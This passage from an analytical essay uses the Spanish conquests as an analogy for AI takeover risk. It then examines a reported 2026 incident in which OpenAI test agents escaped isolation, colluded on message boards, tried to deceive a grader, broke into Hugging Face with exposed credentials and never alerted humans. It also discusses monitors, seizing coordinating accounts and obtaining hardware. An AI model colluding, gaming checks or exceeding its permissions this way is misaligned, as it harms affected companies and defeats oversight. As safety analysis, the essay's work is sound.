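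At the final siege, 1,000 Spaniards fighting 80,000 defenders without allies would each have needed to be 80 times as effective as a defender under the linear law, and 6,400 times as effective under the square law. But they had at least 80,000 allies. If the lowest estimates for both sides are right, the two sides were roughly equal in number, and the Spanish side also had horses, cannons and ships. Hunger and smallpox also killed defenders, which neither law accounts for.

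Neither law fits the capture of Atahualpa, because most of his army never fought. For Afonso's campaigns, the square law is a reasonable model of cannon fire between ships, but a fleet that can choose its target may only have to fight one port at a time. Division could also hurt the invaders, as when Manco Inca's forces destroyed the four Spanish columns separately, though they could not defeat the Spaniards in Cuzco.

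None of the three conquerors had to face the whole population at once. In Mexico, much of it fought on the Spanish side, and in Peru, the army held back while its ruler was a prisoner. Most of these divisions existed before the conquerors arrived. Tlaxcala and the Aztecs had been enemies for decades, and the Inca civil war was already under way.

### How often do small forces win?

A list of famous conquerors can show that small forces sometimes win, but not how often. Kokotajlo anticipated this criticism and argued that three such conquests by people from the same small region, within a few decades, could hardly be a coincidence. He had started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted similar cases, and then found Afonso. This was a fair test of whether other successes existed, but it could not show how many similar attempts failed.

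Asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, which he said nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. If those parties are counted, Cortés and Pizarro were two successes in 8 to 14 attempts, a rate of 14 to 25%. If only expeditions that reached a large American empire are counted, the rate is two out of two. Neither rate is reliable, because the first rests on a guess and the second leaves out everyone who failed on the way.

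Small forces seem less successful outside the Americas. According to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of Sharman's book, European powers held mostly small coastal footholds in Africa and Asia between 1500 and 1800. The surviving accounts are also biased. Restall notes that veterans of the Mexican war wrote to promote themselves and had strong reason to make their victory sound astonishing.

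This criticism does not refute Kokotajlo's claim, because he said only that such conquests are occasionally possible. A low success rate could still be dangerous if there are many attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 79%.

### What carries over to AI agents

Of the advantages the Spanish had, the division among their opponents carries over most directly to AI. Companies and countries already compete, and each might accept a dangerous AI's help against its rivals, as Tlaxcala accepted Spanish help against the Aztecs. Kokotajlo suggested imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers end up in charge of the winning side. AI agents can also recruit one another, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

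Pizarro could command people who had never met him because they were used to obeying the emperor he had captured. An AI agent that took over the account issuing instructions to thousands of others would have a similar advantage, however cooperative the others were. The Spaniards had much more trouble conquering the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture. A cooperative majority therefore must be able to act together without relying on a center that one agent can seize.

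The role of disease in the Spanish conquests is a poor guide to what an AI defector could do. The Spaniards did not plan the smallpox epidemics, which spread because people in the Americas had no immunity. An AI would have to create or find a comparable weapon.

Cortés's men could also eat local food and take what they needed from villages, while an AI agent needs chips, electricity and network access, most of which people currently own. People may be able to shut off an agent's access to these, whereas the Aztecs could not disable Spanish swords. That advantage shrinks if the agent can rent or steal hardware in many places.

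Relying on human followers made the conquistadors weaker in some ways. Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat, and Pizarro's Spaniards ended up fighting one another. Copies of one AI agent might be easier to keep together. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* adds that the analogy assumes that alignment fails and that competing AIs emerge, some of which expect to lose strength relative to the others. An AI expecting this decline would have a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success.

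## The Hugging Face incident: when the majority changes sides

Cortés found allies because the peoples of Mexico were already divided. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, even though nearly all of the agents were copies of the same model. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face.

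OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published separate accounts of the incident on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses messages and transcripts that OpenAI shared to reconstruct what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers more of the training before the attack.

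### From a request for help to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved this way, which the test's developers had not intended. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

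Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's technical report says the company had trained it for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other things. On July 8, one copy with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software library. It left a request for help there, and other agents replied. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the library as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

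| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 8, about 23:00 | One agent starts the board, and within three hours of its first message 53 agents are posting |
| July 9, morning | An agent with a much larger budget takes over the founder's research and begins assigning work |
| July 10, about 09:40 | One agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| July 11, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers |
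| July 11, 08:00 to 09:00 | More agents join the attack than in any other hour |
| July 11, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on the servers and becomes a leading coordinator |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

The agents moved from obeying the rules to attacking a company in stages. In the first hours, most of their messages were about valid solutions to the tasks, although OpenAI had not allowed them to work together. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed an automated grader would check how they had obtained each flag. By July 10, most messages were about deceiving this grader. Agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for information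 about how the grader worked.

OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. Agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### A majority of which population?

About 700 agents took part in the attack. Whether that was a majority depends on which agents one counts:

| Population | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
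| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | At most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

In the top row, which takes "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000, more than 96% of the agents took no part in the attack. But most of them never found the board, so they never had to decide whether to join. Their absence is not evidence of a cooperative majority that would have refused.

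The middle row understates how willing agents were to join. Fewer than a tenth of the 533 stayed out, at most about 53, so most of the roughly 500 board users who never joined must have been outside that group. Many of them had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived after it had wound down.

The 533 are the best evidence of what an agent on the board would do when the opportunity came. But they don't represent agents in general well, because agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues also caution that some of the 90% may have taken part only briefly.

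Early on July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in activity directed at Hugging Face. Within hours, nearly all of them were, so counting agents by what they had done so far would have given little warning. In the replicator equation, a disposition becomes more common because agents that have it leave more copies. In this incident, the same agents changed their behavior, which takes minutes instead of generations.

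Counting cooperative models under ordinary working conditions would also have been misleading. OpenAI later found that its models' rate of trying to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. As with GPT-5's peasants and kings in SovSim, whether a model counts as cooperative depends on the test conditions.

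### How much did a few agents matter?

An agent with the same task as the founder became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and about 5% by July 11. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

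Single discoveries had even larger effects. After one of the 533 agents (about 0.2%) found a way to read Hugging Face's files and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. The best-shot rule applied here because one success was enough and every other agent could use it immediately.

A handful of agents do not seem to have controlled the rest, since the main coordinator did not lead the attack. It sent some assignments once the attack was under way, in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents were supposed to break into. It apparently stopped pursuing the attack when no agent found a connection. By then, other agents had taken over the coordination.

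The motives of those who joined also suggest that command played a limited role. The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour and list every motive it found:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
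| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail, but the gap between 97 and 25 is large. Nearly all the agents already had a goal that the attack seemed to serve, and most joined without any sign that another agent had told them to.

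Few of the discoveries depended on one particular agent. Another group had started a separate message board about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board did not know about it. Agents in training had built similar boards since May. An agent in training had also used an exposed Hugging Face credential on May 13, and others found six more on May 26. If each of 500 agents has an independent 1% chance of making a discovery, there is a 99% chance at least one will. Removing the first agent to make a discovery would probably only have delayed the attack.

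### Cooperation in the service of the wrong norm

The incident supports the majority argument in one respect, because it shows that AI agents can sustain demanding norms among themselves without a central authority. The agents answered one another's questions, shared tools freely and set rules for who could change shared files. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that exploited others' work while contributing nothing. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who they were and had signed 429 messages by the end of July 13.

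Some agents gave up their chances of passing to help the group. The group needed volunteers for experiments that would help it learn how the grader worked but could crash a volunteer's run. Recruiters looked for agents that were near the end of their budgets or expected the grader to disqualify them anyway. One agent that had promised to take part wanted to keep working for two more hours. Another urged it to honor its commitment because the result could help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests that it went ahead.

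A cooperative majority would rely on these habits, but the agents used them to help one another cheat and gave little weight to the interests of OpenAI and Hugging Face. A population of agents can be highly cooperative internally while its members defect against people.

The agents also did not always cooperate well. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied.

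### Refusals, a veto and no alarm

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its instructions covered only the program it had been given, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorization, although the peer had no more right to authorize the attack than it did.

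Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI quotes two agents that withdrew from the attack and says some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

None of this gives a reliable count of refusals. The investigators looked for ethical hesitation in a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts. Up to about 53 of the 533 agents did not join, but some of them may have been busy with other work.

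In the clearest case of restraint, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for permission to use it. It asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the plan because it considered the email a form of social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The vetoing agent may itself have been helping to break into a company at the time, since its name differs only in the capitalization of one letter from that of the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

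The veto shows that a single objection could change what another agent did, at least when that agent had asked for objections. Nobody held a comparable vote on the attack itself. Most of those who objected to it left, but this had little effect because they were few and the attackers still had hundreds of other partners.

No agent is known to have alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some instead used the message board to report the problem to the agents causing it.

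### How reliable are the findings?

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and could not run the research model themselves. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all of their evidence comes from the final week. It excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

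They were most thorough in checking who had written the messages. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose transcripts they had, which is good reason to trust the rough number of agents on the board. They could do this only on the third visit, because the transcripts available earlier covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Their account may therefore make the agents seem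 more principled, or better organized, than they were.

Their figure for alerts to humans could also be too low, since a model that shares a blind spot with the agents might miss some alerts. But an alert that reached someone at OpenAI or Hugging Face would probably have left other evidence.

### Why copies of one model are not independent votes

Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model, and about 5% were copies of Sol. When 480 out of 533 people make the same choice, their agreement can be informative because each person brings separate experience and judgment. Copies of one model lack that independence, as in the example of agents approving a payment.

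Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the agents' decisions are independent and 1 if they always match. If every pair of n agents has the same correlation, their average decision carries as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent decisions. For 533 agents and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. Now suppose there are two equally common kinds of situation, one in which 90% of a model's copies join an attack and one in which 10% do. The correlation is then 0.64, and 533 copies are worth fewer than two independent agents. Adding another 10,000 copies would barely change this.

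The lack of alerts fits this picture. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of no alerts would be about 1 in 170,000. The actual chance per agent may have been much lower because they had no obvious way to report, but they all faced that same obstacle. A large population offers many potential whistleblowers only if its members differ in ways that affect whether they speak up.

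The agents acted alike partly because they shared training and partly because they read the same messages. Separating the two causes would require giving isolated copies the same opportunity and counting how many took it. The May incidents offer some evidence, because an agent in training used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file before any joint attack had begun.

The two models may have joined the attack at different rates. The investigators searched for traces of the board and collected 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers were copies of the research model, about 60% of its copies on the board took part, compared with about 30% of Sol's. These figures are rough, and the two groups may have arrived at different times or had different budgets. Still, the figures suggest that more members might have stayed out if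 the board had had a more even mix of models.

Correlation can also help people. If a model's training makes it refuse in a given situation, nearly every copy will refuse, and a developer that corrects a fault can correct it in all of them. The number of kinds of situations the developer has tested then matters much more than the number of copies running.

### Can a small group tip a population?

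The agents that changed the direction of the board resemble what researchers call a committed minority, a small group that never changes its behavior and may get the rest to switch. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with people. Participants met in pairs and earned money if they both chose the same name for a pictured face. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. Committed minorities of about 25% of the group could overturn the convention, while smaller ones failed.

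A simple model shows why there is a threshold. Suppose a share c of the population always uses a new name, and everyone else uses it if at least two of their last three partners did. If x is the share of the whole population using the new name, the chance of seeing it at least twice in three meetings is 3x² − 2x³. The population stops changing when

x = c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

With a committed minority of 10%, the new name spreads to about 17% of the population and then stalls. With 12%, it takes over completely. The threshold is exactly one ninth, or 11%. It depends heavily on how readily the others switch:

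| An ordinary member switches after seeing the new name in | Committed share needed to convert everyone |
|---|---|
| At least one of the last three meetings | Any share above zero |
| At least two of the last three | 11% |
| All of the last three | 67% |

A population that already leans toward the new behavior therefore needs almost no push, while one that leans against it can resist a majority.

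In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar naming game with agents built on language models. Agents met in pairs, remembered only their recent meetings and earned points for choosing the same name. The populations settled on shared names without central direction, and they favored some names even when individual agents showed no preference for them at the start. Committed minorities could overturn an established convention, but the size they needed varied widely between models and depended on whether the population's bias favored the minority's name or the established one.

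There is therefore no single tipping point for AI agents, and Centola and colleagues' 25% figure shouldn't be used as one. These games are also an imperfect model of the Hugging Face incident. In the games, one name is as good as another, so players have no reason except habit to resist a new one. In July, the agents had instructions that ruled out the attack, and many recognized this. The others joined because they saw a use for something the leading agents had shown to work, not because those agents repeated themselves.

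Both their peers' example and direct pressure seem to have influenced the agents in July. Most agents joined without an assignment, and at least one gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Direct pressure seemed to work on the agent that received the "GO" and on the one that had promised to risk its run.

### One powerful defector or a shared disposition?

The evidence fits shared training better than it fits one unusually capable defector corrupting a population that would otherwise have kept the norm, so the incident is not a clear case of a single agent outweighing the majority. The attackers were mostly copies of one model, wanted the same information, and had repeatedly invented the same forbidden ways of communicating. The founder of the board asked for help with a task and had no plan to attack Hugging Face at the time.

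OpenAI's study of the model's training supports this reading. During a training run that contributed to the research model, complex forms of cheating became more common, and the training rewarded some of them. Unauthorized communication also increased. OpenAI believes this communication began when agents trained to work in teams kept communicating on tasks they were supposed to do alone. The research model had also trained while an earlier message board and unintended internet access were available, and by July it had probably learned to look for both.

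Individual agents still made a difference. One had to start the board, which let copies with different tasks combine their discoveries. Coordinators reduced duplicated work, and the agent that found the flaw in Hugging Face's defenses determined when the attack took off. The investigators' AI model identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators. All eleven had stopped by early July 12, and activity fell sharply afterwards. But many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how well the others could have managed without leaders.

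"The majority changed sides" is therefore only partly accurate. The agents on the board had already been cheating for days when they turned to Hugging Face, and they had never shown that they would respect people's interests under pressure. A population trained to do so might not collapse as quickly, but the incident shows that people can't assume they have such a population just because most of its members have behaved well so far.

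### The people who could have stopped it

Since nobody on the board raised an alarm, stopping the attack was left to people and monitoring systems outside it, and they had several chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using another board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

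In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the software library and caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the library, which erased the board, and resumed testing on July 7, before the leaders handling the response understood how much the agents had been communicating. A new board appeared the next day, because erasing the messages had not changed the model that wrote them.

OpenAI already had systems that monitored models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this claim in hindsight, after adjusting the monitoring to detect this kind of behavior. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff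 are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Shutting down the agents responsible may not be enough if others can find what those agents left behind. On July 19, copies of a different internal model found stored keys and code from the earlier intrusion. They used these to regain administrator access to the software library, although none of them had taken part in the original attack.
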